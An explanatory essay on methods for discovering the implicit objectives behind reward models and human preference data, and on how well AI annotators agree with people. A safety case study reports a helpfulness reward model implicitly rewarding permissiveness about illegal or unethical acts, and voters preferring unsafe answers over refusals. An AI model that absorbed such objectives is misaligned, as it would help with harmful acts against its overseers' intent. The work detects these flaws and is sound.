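*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, by Edward Chen, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, starts from the score that a reward model gives during training. Their tool, Obj-Disco, tries to approximate that score with a short list of objectives:

$$r_\phi(x,y) \approx C\big(\hat r_{n_1}(x,y), \dots, \hat r_{n_k}(x,y)\big)$$

For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, a language model gives a score $\hat r_n$ between 0 and 1 for each objective, and $C$ combines the scores. In the simplest case, $C$ is a weighted sum.

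The algorithm builds the list one objective at a time:

1. From a random pool of prompts, it picks those where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads responses to those prompts from successive saved copies of the model in training, and proposes objectives that would describe how the responses changed. It also sees the current list, so that it can avoid repeats.
3. The algorithm picks the proposal that most reduces the remaining error.
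4. Several language models score responses on that objective, to test whether its description is clear enough to give consistent scores. The algorithm also checks whether the average score follows a simple curve over the course of training. If the objective fails either test, the algorithm rejects it.

Suppose the list contains only "is longer", but the reward model gives high scores to some short responses. The algorithm will send those cases to the proposer, which may find that the short responses give unusually practical advice. This works better than asking for ideas at random, because each proposal has to account for something the list doesn't yet cover. However, a real objective that rises early in training and then falls might not fit any of the curves that the curve test permits.

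Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin report that Obj-Disco captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. They trained one model on the discovered objectives and another on the true reward, then divided the first model's average true reward by the second's. A model could earn most of the reward by following one or two objectives that matter a lot, so a result above 0.9 doesn't mean the tool found 90% of the objectives. The calculation also doesn't subtract the reward the model would have earned before training, so part of the 90% may have nothing to do with the discovered objectives.

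A case study on safety compares discovery with a fixed list more directly. The researchers trained a model with an openly available reward model for helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco produced three objectives: more specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27), and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It found at least one misaligned objective like the third in 58.8% of 34 runs. A method based partly on VibeCheck did so in 20.6% of runs, and asking a language model for a list never did. With a fixed list of 15 objectives, the figure was 44.1%, which is five runs fewer than Obj-Disco and within the margin of error of its result. A list written in advance can therefore come close, at least when the people who wrote it guessed the right kind of problem.

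### Who checks the names?

The English description of a statistical feature can be wrong, so Movva and colleagues had a smaller GPT-5 model label 300 other pairs for each description and measured how well the labels correlated with the feature's values. They kept the best of each feature's five descriptions if its correlation was statistically significant. This is a stricter test than asking a model whether its own explanation sounds right, because the feature's values come from a separate calculation. But with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass, so some descriptions could fit their features only loosely. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading examples.

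Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The match rate for inactive features suggests that many descriptions are broad or that the model matched them generously, but the gap is still large. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that people can understand the descriptions, but they don't show that the descriptions are right.

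The most convincing evidence comes from changing the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, where people had mostly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no loss in overall performance. This probably wouldn't have worked if the feature had tracked something other than refusal.

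Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin define an interpretable objective for Obj-Disco as one that a person would score in the same way from its description, but the algorithm uses language models in place of the person. In a separate study, the researchers showed people example responses that Obj-Disco had selected for an objective and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were random and 25% expected from guessing. In a second study, people saw a response from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, more often than any of the other three.

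### Comparing the tools on the same data

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten objectives from each method on each dataset. Their method produced 43 statistically significant predictors of people's choices out of 50, compared with 28 out of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the Chatbot Arena voters' preferences for Markdown formatting and for unsafe answers, and tended to produce general statements such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". When the researchers put both sets of objectives into one regression, 34 from their method and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI were significant, so each method had found things that the other had not.

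In a separate comparison, Findeis and colleagues tested Feedback Forensics, Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all three. They ran VibeCheck for one round of discovery instead of the default three, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In both comparisons, the researchers were testing their own tools against others, and Findeis and colleagues had developed both Feedback Forensics and Inverse Constitutional AI.

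To compare the preferences of experts and non-experts, Feedback Forensics used its fixed list of objectives and one set of labels for both groups. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for the experts and 0.35 for the non-experts. The other two tools had to run separately for each group, and neither produced an identical objective for both.

The constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI reproduced the choices no better than the judge did without guidance. Most of the proposed principles fitted only the pair they came from. Of the 400 the method tested, it kept three for the experts and five for the non-experts, and most of these were versions of "more detailed". This is unsurprising, since the method had also failed to beat the default annotator on the original AlpacaEval choices, and a constitution can add little when the judge already shares people's preferences.

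VibeCheck returned nine axes for the experts and ten for the non-experts. The two lists share no names, but several are similar, such as "Depth of Content" and "Content Depth", or "Safety Considerations" and "Safety Awareness". A person could match several axes by hand but would have to decide whether similar names mean the same thing. Even then, the scores from separate runs aren't on the same scale.

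The discovery tools found candidate objectives that are missing from the fixed list of 40. Inverse Constitutional AI found level of detail, and VibeCheck found completeness and technical complexity. A sensible way to combine the approaches is to use discovery to extend the list, then score the extended list on pairs that weren't used for discovery.

Findeis and colleagues also tested whether the tools agree when they measure the same thing. They took the ten objectives with the strongest scores in Feedback Forensics, wrote each one as an axis for VibeCheck, and used the experts' choices.

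| Objective | Feedback Forensics | VibeCheck |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| is more verbose | 0.23 | −0.00 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| is more factually correct | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| provides more examples | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| uses more formal language | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| is more empathetic to the user | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.12 | 0.20 |
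| is more polite | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| provides a numbered list format | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The tools' scores have the same sign for eight of the ten objectives, and some are very close. The exceptions are verbosity and concision, where VibeCheck's scores are almost zero. Its score for factual correctness is also almost zero and counts as agreement only because it is slightly positive, so the tools really agree on about seven objectives.

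The two tools' disagreement on verbosity is surprising, because verbosity is one of the easiest objectives to judge. The most likely cause is a difference in how the tools prompt the judge, or in how Findeis and colleagues worded the two ends of the axis. Counting the words in each response would show which tool is more accurate. Politeness and empathy can't be checked with a count like this, and because both tools relied on GPT-4o-mini, they could agree on those objectives and both be wrong.

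## How often do AI annotators agree with people?

Findeis and colleagues compared an AI's labels for individual personality traits with those of two human labellers, using 101 pairs of responses and ten objectives. Researchers had often compared AI and human verdicts on which response is better, but Findeis and colleagues knew of no earlier study that tested an AI's labels for individual traits. When the people and the AI both saw a difference between two responses, they usually picked the same one. The AI and the people agreed less often on whether there was a difference, and the two people also agreed with each other less often on this.

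### Two labellers and ten objectives

The team drew the pairs at random from the Chatbot Arena sample, leaving out any with language or content problems. The ten objectives were the five that ranked highest and the five that ranked lowest in an earlier analysis of the same data, which used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. Each person made 1,010 judgements, one for each objective on each pair. They first decided whether the objective was relevant, meaning that it distinguished the two responses. If it was, they picked the response that showed it more.

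Both labellers were among the paper's authors, because the team lacked the resources to find anyone else. Neither saw the AI's labels, so those labels couldn't influence their own. But they had worked on the toolkit and had probably formed a shared idea of what counts as "a more avoidant tone". Two people from outside the team might agree less, both with each other and with the AI.

The study left out the other 30 objectives on the standard list. These include "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" and "compliments the user's question or prompt", two of the objectives that would have mattered most in the GPT-4o case.

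To get one set of human labels, the researchers merged the two people's answers:

- If both people found the objective irrelevant, the merged label is "irrelevant".
- If both picked the same response, that response is the merged label.
- If one picked a response and the other found the objective irrelevant, the pick stands.
- If they picked opposite responses, the merged label is "irrelevant".

These rules make the AI's choices look a little better than they would against one person, because the test of which response the AI picks excludes pairs where the two people contradicted each other. The rules also count an objective as relevant if even one person considers it relevant, which matters a lot for politeness.

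### The averages

Relevance agreement is how often two annotators agree on whether an objective distinguishes the responses. Choice agreement is how often they pick the same response when both find the objective relevant. Random answers would give about 0.5 on either measure. The table shows averages over the ten objectives, and the AI figures are also averages over three runs.

| Comparison | Relevance agreement | Choice agreement |
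|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (multi-vote) with merged human labels | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (multi-vote) with merged human labels | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini (multi-vote) with merged human labels | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (multi-vote) with merged human labels | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (single-vote) with merged human labels | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| One person with the other | 0.82 | 0.88 |

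In multi-vote, the model labels each pair three times, and the toolkit treats the objective as irrelevant unless all three votes agree. This excludes many doubtful labels from the choice comparison. The main results in *Feedback Forensics* use single votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the row with 0.80 and 0.88 is the one that applies to them.

Gemini with multi-vote scored 0.95 against the two people's merged labels, while the people scored 0.88 against each other. Much of this gap arises because the merged labels exclude direct contradictions between the people, whereas their own score compares their raw answers. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that Gemini understood the objectives better than they did. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which presents a large dataset of AI feedback, shows a similar effect for overall preference. GPT-4 matched individual human labellers on 59.7% of comparisons,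 but matched the majority vote of three labellers on 68.6%. A majority vote is easier to match because it cancels some of each person's errors and quirks.

Findeis and colleagues also compared multi-vote Gemini with each person separately. Its choice agreement was 0.91 with one and 0.95 with the other, both above the average of 0.88 between the two people. But the human average is lowered by a score of 0.50 on "more strictly follows the requested output format", which probably reflects one match in two pairs. Without that objective, the two people agree at 0.92, and Gemini agrees with them at 0.90 and 0.94. Gemini therefore picks the same side as a person about as often as another person does, at least for these ten objectives and two people.

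The current paper has no matching comparison for single-vote Gemini. The closest is an earlier version of the study, in Findeis's thesis, in which one person labelled 100 pairs. Single-vote Gemini's agreement with that person was 0.78 on relevance and 0.86 on choice.

*Feedback Forensics* calls GPT-5-mini the strongest model on choice, although its average is slightly below Gemini's. GPT-5-mini scores at least 0.86 on every objective, while Gemini falls to 0.78 on one. The team still chose Gemini because GPT-5-mini generated many "thinking" tokens, which made it notably more expensive. They chose single-vote because multi-vote costs three times as much. For users who don't mind the cost, they recommend GPT-5-mini or a larger model with multi-vote. With 101 pairs, a difference of one or two hundredths between models means very little.

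### From formatting to facts

Agreement varies widely between objectives, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the two people's agreement with each other to single-vote Gemini's agreement with their merged labels.

| Objective | People: relevance | People: relevance kappa | People: choice | Gemini: relevance | Gemini: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
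| has more structured formatting | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| is more factually correct | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| is more concise | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
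| refuses to answer the question | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| ends with a follow-up question | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| is more polite | 0.78 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Verbosity and formatting are easy to compare, because a reader can see at a glance which response is longer or has more headings and bullet points. Even GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest averages of the four models, reached 0.91 on verbosity and 0.97 on formatting with multi-vote.

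Factual correctness is much harder. Single-vote Gemini scored 0.64, when guessing would give 0.50. The two people agreed with each other at 0.90, so the objective is clear enough to label. Gemini more likely struggles because it has to know which claims are true, and it answers for all 40 objectives in one reply, without any written checking. GPT-5-mini scored 0.96, which suggests that its extra thinking helped, although it also had three votes. Gemini with three votes reached 0.78.

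The 0.64 is a rough estimate. The published agreement figures imply that the merged human labels mark a difference in factual correctness in about 19 of the 101 pairs. Even if Gemini picked a side in all 19, the margin of error would be more than 20 points in either direction. This uncertainty matters because factual correctness has the third-highest strength of the 40 objectives on the Chatbot Arena sample. The two stronger objectives, verbosity and structured formatting, have much more reliable labels.

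Agreement on confidence depends on who provides the labels. With multi-vote, Gemini matched one labeller's choices 61% of the time and the other's 88%. The two people may have given different weight to avoiding hedging and making bold claims, either of which can make a response sound confident.

On concision, Gemini often labelled two responses as no different where people saw a difference, but when it did label one as more concise, people had nearly always chosen the same one. Its relevance agreement was only 0.59, and with multi-vote it fell to 0.42, the lowest figure for any model and objective except GPT-4o-mini's 0.37 on formatting. People seem to have treated "is more concise" as the reverse of "is more verbose", because their agreement figures for the two are almost identical. Gemini did not, and in the larger Chatbot Arena sample, too, it chose a response on concision only about half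 as often as on verbosity. The human labels suggest that this gap comes from how Gemini interprets the word "concise". GPT-5-mini, at 0.80, and GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.77, came much closer to the human labels.

### Why relevance is harder than choice

Suppose one response has 200 words and the other has 210. People will agree on which is longer, but they may disagree on whether it "is more verbose", because the objective doesn't specify how big the difference must be. One person may ignore ten words while another always picks the longer response. The labellers noticed this as they worked, and found the relevance of an objective to a pair more ambiguous than the choice of response.

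The gap between relevance agreement and choice agreement is wider because choice agreement covers only the pairs where both annotators saw a difference, and these tend to be the clearest cases. If one annotator sees a slight difference in politeness and the other sees none, the pair lowers relevance agreement but doesn't affect choice agreement.

The AI and the people also followed different procedures. The people first decided whether an objective was relevant, while the AI had no separate step for this and was instructed to vote even if unsure. An AI instructed this way will find more objectives relevant than a person who can stop after deciding there is no real difference. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the instructions, and a developer could reduce it by telling both the people and the AI how large a difference has to be to count.

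### How 78% agreement can be close to chance

The two people agreed on the relevance of politeness in 78% of pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. Kappa is low because, given how often each person found politeness relevant, they would have agreed on most pairs by chance.

Suppose each person marks it as relevant in 14 of the 101 pairs, and that 3 of those pairs are the same. Then 11 pairs have a mark from one person only, another 11 have a mark from the other only, and 76 have none. The people agree on 3 + 76 = 79 pairs, which is 78%. Now suppose instead that each had scattered 14 marks at random. They would both mark about 2 pairs by luck, and would agree on about 76% of pairs overall, mostly because both would usually find nothing. Kappa is then

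$$\kappa = \frac{0.782 - 0.761}{1 - 0.761} \approx 0.09$$

These counts reproduce both published figures. The people agreed that politeness was relevant to 3 pairs, but they would have agreed on about 2 by chance, so their labels share almost no information about when politeness is relevant.

For relevance, chance agreement depends on how often each person used each label. The strength metric's fixed value of 0.5 wouldn't work here, because the program shuffles responses A and B but not the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant". Two people who both rarely label an objective relevant will often agree by chance. Findeis and colleagues warn that this makes kappa hard to compare between objectives, since the same percentage of agreement gives a lower kappa when an objective is very rare or very common. Even so, the average kappa of 0.34 is a better measure of how well the people agreed on relevance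 than the average agreement of 0.82.

The same caution applies to the AI's relevance scores, for which the researchers give no kappa. An annotator that answered "None" to every politeness question would match the merged labels in 76 of 101 pairs (75%), while single-vote Gemini matched them in 74%. Gemini did pick sides, but its relevance labels were no closer to the people's than constant "None" answers would be. This is partly due to the merging rule. In this reconstruction, only one of the two people marked 22 of the 25 pairs that count as relevant, so the labels Gemini was compared with were themselves close to arbitrary.

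GPT-4o-mini's relevance agreement with people on "has a more avoidant tone" was 0.88, but all of the agreement came from pairs where neither GPT-4o-mini nor the people found an avoidant tone relevant.

### Perfect scores from two or three pairs

High choice agreement is also weaker evidence when an objective is rare, because it is based on few pairs. If the two people both found politeness relevant in only 3 pairs, perfect choice agreement means that they picked the same response in all 3, which would happen one time in eight if they chose at random.

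Working back from the published figures in the same way gives about 3 shared pairs for refusals, 2 for follow-up questions and 5 for avoidant tone, the other objectives on which the people scored 1.00. Small counts can also produce low scores. The 0.67 for confident statements fits 2 matches in 3 pairs, and the 0.50 for following the output format fits 1 match in 2. Findeis and colleagues print any figure based on three pairs or fewer in grey, but still include these figures in the averages.

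This affects how to read the two people's average kappa for choice, which is 0.60. The average covers only six objectives. Kappa is undefined for the other four because both people picked the same position, A or B, in every shared pair, which can easily happen with a handful of pairs. Of the six, confidence has a kappa of 0.40 and output format has a kappa of 0. The remaining four are verbosity, concision, formatting and factual correctness, which each have at least ten shared pairs and a kappa between 0.78 and 0.84. When both people see a difference on one of these four objectives, they agree very well about its direction, better than the 0.60 average would suggest.

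The AI's perfect scores have the same weakness. Every model scored 1.00 on refusal, but the merged labels contain only about 5 pairs in which the responses differ on it. This study is therefore weak evidence that the models can tell a refusal from an answer, though it would be surprising if a current model couldn't.

A few pairs can change an average considerably. GPT-4o-mini's average choice agreement was 0.68 in the thesis by Findeis and is 0.88 in the current paper. Most of the rise comes from two objectives that scored 0.00 in the thesis. Following the output format now scores 0.83, while avoidant tone is blank and excluded from the average because there were no pairs to compare. Without these two objectives, the average rises only from about 0.85 to 0.88. GPT-4o-mini therefore hardly improved, and nearly all of the change comes from the second labeller and the treatment of an empty cell.

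Any random sample will have this problem with rare objectives. To test refusals or sycophancy properly, researchers would need to select pairs whose responses are likely to differ in that way and give those to the labellers. *Feedback Forensics Annotations*, a public dataset from the account rdnfn, includes the human and AI labels from the study.

### Overall preference, and a harder attribute

Early studies of AI judges asked them which response was better. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people at least 80% of the time, but other figures from 2023 are lower. *UltraFeedback* reports 59.7% agreement with three students, who agreed with one another at similar rates. The students labelled 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss, so random answers would match about 33% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people agreed with each other on 62.7% of rankings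 and with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 60.5%.

Compared with these figures, a choice agreement of 0.88 or 0.95 suggests that named objectives are far easier to label than overall quality, but part of the difference comes from how agreement is counted. *UltraFeedback* includes ties, while choice agreement leaves out every pair where either annotator saw no difference. If "irrelevant" counts as a third answer, the two authors gave the same answer on verbosity in roughly 62% of pairs, about the same as people achieve on overall preference. They picked opposite responses on verbosity in only about 6 of the 101 pairs, and nearly all their other disagreements were about whether the difference was worth marking.

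Some named attributes are harder to label than verbosity. *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, a forum post by the creator of a dataset of fictional scenes, describes a test with six writing rules. A volunteer labelled 100 scenes before any program did. One rule was whether the scene turns an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. The volunteer found this in 9 scenes, Grok in none, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The reported kappas are all below 0.03.

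ChatGPT 5.5 still had the highest raw agreement, at 84.5% across all six rules. But the volunteer's labels were very lopsided on five of the rules, with 99 of 100 scenes getting the same label in one case, so an annotator that ignored the scenes and gave the volunteer's most common answer for each rule would have matched about 90% of the labels. The post is weak evidence about AI annotators in general, since it covers single texts instead of pairs and relies on one volunteer's reading of one person's rules. Still, two of its models date from 2026, so newer models don't automatically solve the problem. When a definition leaves room for interpretation, capable models can read it in very different ways.

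### The November 2026 rerun

The AI labels in the *Feedback Forensics* study date from September 2025. In November 2026, six AI annotators labelled the same 101 pairs: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and, again, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each annotator voted once with the responses in each order, and another set of labels keeps only the votes that were the same in both orders. The annotators labelled the pairs for all 40 objectives, but the comparison includes only the ten with human labels.

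So far only this set-up has been described publicly, without any agreement figures, so it doesn't show whether the newer models match people better. Including Gemini 2.5 Flash again gives the newer models a baseline from the same run. Labels that stay the same when the order is swapped will need the same care as multi-vote labels, because dropping the votes that change probably removes hard cases. That can raise choice agreement even if the model judges the remaining pairs no better than before.

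The rerun also uses the same human labels. A newer model can't improve on the perfect score for refusals, and its agreement on when politeness is relevant will still be measured against labels from two people who barely agreed with each other. Factual correctness has the most room for improvement, since Gemini scored 0.64 with a single vote. But with only about 19 pairs, the improvement would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

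## What do labelling errors do to the score?

If the merged human labels are right, Gemini picks the wrong response about 5% of the time for verbosity and 36% of the time for factual correctness. Errors unrelated to the recorded choices pull the score towards zero, while related errors can push it in either direction and can produce a clearly nonzero score for an objective that doesn't distinguish the responses.

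### Random errors shrink the score

Among pairs where the responses actually differ on an objective, let $a$ be the share in which the person chose the response that shows the objective more. The true kappa is then $2a - 1$. Suppose the annotator picks the wrong response with probability $e$, whichever response the person chose. A label then matches the recorded choice if the label is right and the person followed the objective, or if the label is wrong and the person went against it.

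$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

$$\kappa_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,\kappa_{\text{true}}$$

The factor is $1 - 2e$ because each error turns a match into a mismatch, or the reverse, which changes the difference between their counts by two. An annotator that guesses has an $e$ of 0.5, so its kappa is always about zero.

The table applies this to the error rates of single-vote Gemini 2.5 Flash.

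| Labels | $e$ | Factor | Measured kappa if the true kappa is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| average of ten objectives | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| is more factually correct | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Random errors don't reverse the sign of a score unless the annotator is wrong more than half the time, but they can change how objectives rank. An objective with a true kappa of 0.50 and an error rate of 0.36 would score 0.14, below an easily labelled objective with a true kappa of 0.20, which would score 0.18. Comparisons between groups of people are more reliable when the groups' scores use the same labels. On MultiPref, random errors would shrink the verbosity scores of experts and non-experts by the same factor, so the ratio between them would not change.

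Errors about relevance affect the score differently. If the annotator picks a side at random in a pair where it should have answered "None", the label is as likely to match the person's choice as to contradict it. Relevance goes up and kappa goes down, but on average strength stays the same. If the annotator answers "None" when the responses do differ, kappa is calculated without that pair. An annotator that misses half of these pairs at random leaves kappa unchanged but halves the strength. This probably partly explains why concision scores so much lower than verbosity.

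### Errors that follow the choices

Now take 1,000 pairs in which neither response is more polite than the other. The annotator should answer "None" every time, but in 300 pairs it wrongly labels the longer response as more polite. People don't care about politeness here, but they do like length, and they prefer the longer response in 60% of those 300 pairs. The labels match the choices in 180 pairs and contradict them in 120:

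$$\text{strength} = \frac{180 - 120}{1{,}000} = 0.06$$

The true strength is zero. On the Chatbot Arena sample, a score of 0.06 would be larger in magnitude than the score for refusals (−0.05) and not far below the score for bold and italics (0.08).

The significance test doesn't catch this. Chance would produce about 150 matches out of 300, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so 180 is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance. The probability of a result at least this high by chance is about 0.0003, well below the corrected threshold of 0.00125 for 40 objectives. The test correctly detects that the labels are related to the choices, but the labels measure length instead of the stated objective. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some AI judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, so the false score could also be negative.

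Choice agreement with people wouldn't reveal the problem either. People would see no difference in these 300 pairs, so the pairs wouldn't count towards this measure, and the annotator could have perfect choice agreement on the rest of the dataset. Only relevance agreement would fall, and low relevance agreement is easy to attribute to a vague objective.

Factual correctness may be a real case of this kind. Its kappa on the Chatbot Arena sample is 0.35. If Gemini's 36% error rate were accurate and its errors were random, the true kappa would be 0.35/0.28, or 1.25, which is impossible. The error rate may be lower, which is quite possible when the estimate comes from about 19 pairs, or the errors may not be random. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini's labels for factual correctness tend to correlate with its labels for structured formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. They think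 these correlations are often genuine but that the annotator's biases may exaggerate them. If Gemini tends to mistake a well-organised answer for a correct one, and voters like well-organised answers, some of the score for correctness reflects voters' preference for formatting.

A similar problem could affect the comparison between people and GPT-4-Turbo on MultiPref, where GPT-4-Turbo's choices aligned more strongly than people's with several traits. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people do. But Gemini supplied the trait labels, and it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4-Turbo. Shared mistakes would raise GPT-4-Turbo's scores even if the traits influenced its choices no more than people's.

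### Accuracy alone doesn't settle it

Suppose people follow an objective in half of the relevant pairs, so the true kappa is zero. Suppose also that the annotator is wrong in 5% of the pairs where the person followed the objective and in 19% of the pairs where the person went against it. Its overall error rate is 12%, as in the second row of the table. If the errors were random, the measured kappa would stay at zero. With these errors, measured agreement is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.57, which gives a kappa of 0.14.

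*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the truth in a share $r$ of cases, the average it produces can be off by up to $1 - r$ in either direction. Kappa doubles the scale, so an error rate of 0.12 could move it by up to 0.24, the entire kappa measured for structured formatting on Chatbot Arena. With an error rate of 0.05, it could move by at most 0.10, so the kappa of 0.16 measured for verbosity would stay positive even in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely because every error would have to favour the same conclusion, but high accuracy doesn't rule it out.

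Dorner and colleagues show that a fairly accurate judge can produce a badly wrong ranking. They used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-4 is 84% accurate. They then ranked Claude Sonnet against fictitious models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. GPT-4's key reversed the true ranking. A model that is better than the judge gains its extra correct answers on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them as mistakes. The set-up is artificial, but when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged ten real leading models, the ranking was also badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Without more information about its errors, a judge would need to agree with the true answers more than 99% of the time to rank models that are two points apart.

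Unlike most objectives, "is more factually correct" effectively has right answers to check labels against. If one response corrects a common misconception that the annotator shares, the annotator will label the other response as more correct, so labels could become less accurate as responses improve.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

Because the bootstrap keeps every label fixed, each resample in the politeness example contains roughly the same proportion of wrong labels. The interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 and excludes the true value of zero. With 10,000 pairs and the same pattern of labelling errors, the interval would narrow to about 0.05 to 0.07, making the false result look more certain.

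The interval reflects some of the effect of random errors, because they make the results vary more from pair to pair, but it leaves out the shift in the average. It estimates the score that the same annotator would produce with an unlimited supply of similar pairs, which may differ from the score that correct labels would produce.

Changing the annotator can move a score by much more than its margin of error. When Findeis and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o, Gemini's labels gave it a strength of −0.12 for "makes more confident statements", while Claude Haiku 4.5's labels for the same responses gave it 0.44. With about 500 pairs, resampling gives a margin of error of at most 0.09, so the two intervals can't overlap. The annotators may have understood "confident" differently, as the two human labellers seem to have, and neither interval includes that uncertainty.

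### Dividing by the error rate

If the errors are random and $e$ is known, dividing the measured kappa by $1 - 2e$ corrects for them. For verbosity on Chatbot Arena, this gives 0.16/0.90, or about 0.18.

The correction moves kappa further from its true value if the labelling errors tend to match the choices. In the example where the true kappa was zero and the measured kappa was 0.14, dividing by 0.76 raises it to 0.18. The correction also overcorrects if the human labels contain errors. If a person and an AI are each wrong in 5% of pairs, independently, they will disagree in 9.5% of pairs. A researcher who attributes all of these disagreements to the AI will divide by 0.81 instead of 0.90.

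Even when the errors are random, a small human sample gives only a rough estimate of $e$. Suppose a person checks 30 relevant pairs and agrees with the AI on 26. The observed agreement is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%, so $e$ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30. A measured kappa of 0.24 could therefore correspond to a true kappa anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either way would take roughly 500 pairs, and each objective needs its own check.

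A better correction uses two accuracy rates. Let $p$ be the annotator's accuracy in pairs where the person followed the objective, and $q$ its accuracy in pairs where the person went against it. Then

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{measured}} - (1-q)}{p + q - 1}$$

In the same example, this gives (0.57 − 0.19)/(0.95 + 0.81 − 1) = 0.50, the correct value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and has an extension for judges whose accuracy varies across the data. In preference data, for instance, an annotator might do well when two responses have similar lengths but badly otherwise. The drawback is that estimating each rate requires enough human labels of its own.

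### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the shift in the score directly, without estimating error rates, by comparing human and AI labels on a random subset of the data. Dorner and colleagues examine this method in detail.

For strength, give each pair a value of 1 if the label matches the recorded choice, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the objective doesn't distinguish the responses. If every pair has a recorded choice, the average of these values is the strength. Let $s$ be the value based on a human label and $\tilde s$ the value based on an AI label. People label $n$ random pairs, and the AI labels those and another $N$:

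$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary AI-based strength, and the second is the human value minus the AI value, averaged over the subset. If the AI-based strength is 0.17 on the large set, and the subset gives 0.19 with AI labels and 0.15 with human labels, the corrected strength is 0.17 − 0.04 = 0.13.

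On average, this correction gives the strength people would have found if they had labelled everything. It works for random errors, errors that follow the choices and errors about relevance, so nobody has to work out which kind the annotator makes. But the subset has to be a random sample of the same dataset, so labels from 101 Chatbot Arena pairs can't be used to correct a score on PRISM.

The price is a wider margin of error. The variance of the estimate is

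$$\operatorname{Var}\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s) + \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s - s)$$

Collecting more AI labels, which are cheap, can make the first term as small as needed, but only more human labels can shrink the second. If the AI annotator is poor, the combined estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In the politeness example, a person who labelled 200 of the 1,000 pairs would find no difference in any of them and correctly estimate a strength of zero. Adding the AI's labels would introduce a margin of error of about 0.08 without improving the estimate.

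A weighted version fixes this by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain average of the human values:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

The best weight, $\lambda^*$, depends on how closely the AI values follow the human ones. In the politeness example they don't follow the human values at all, so the weight is zero and the AI values have no effect on the result.

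### How many human labels can an AI save?

Dorner and colleagues express the benefit as a multiplier on the number of human labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI values, the multiplier is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

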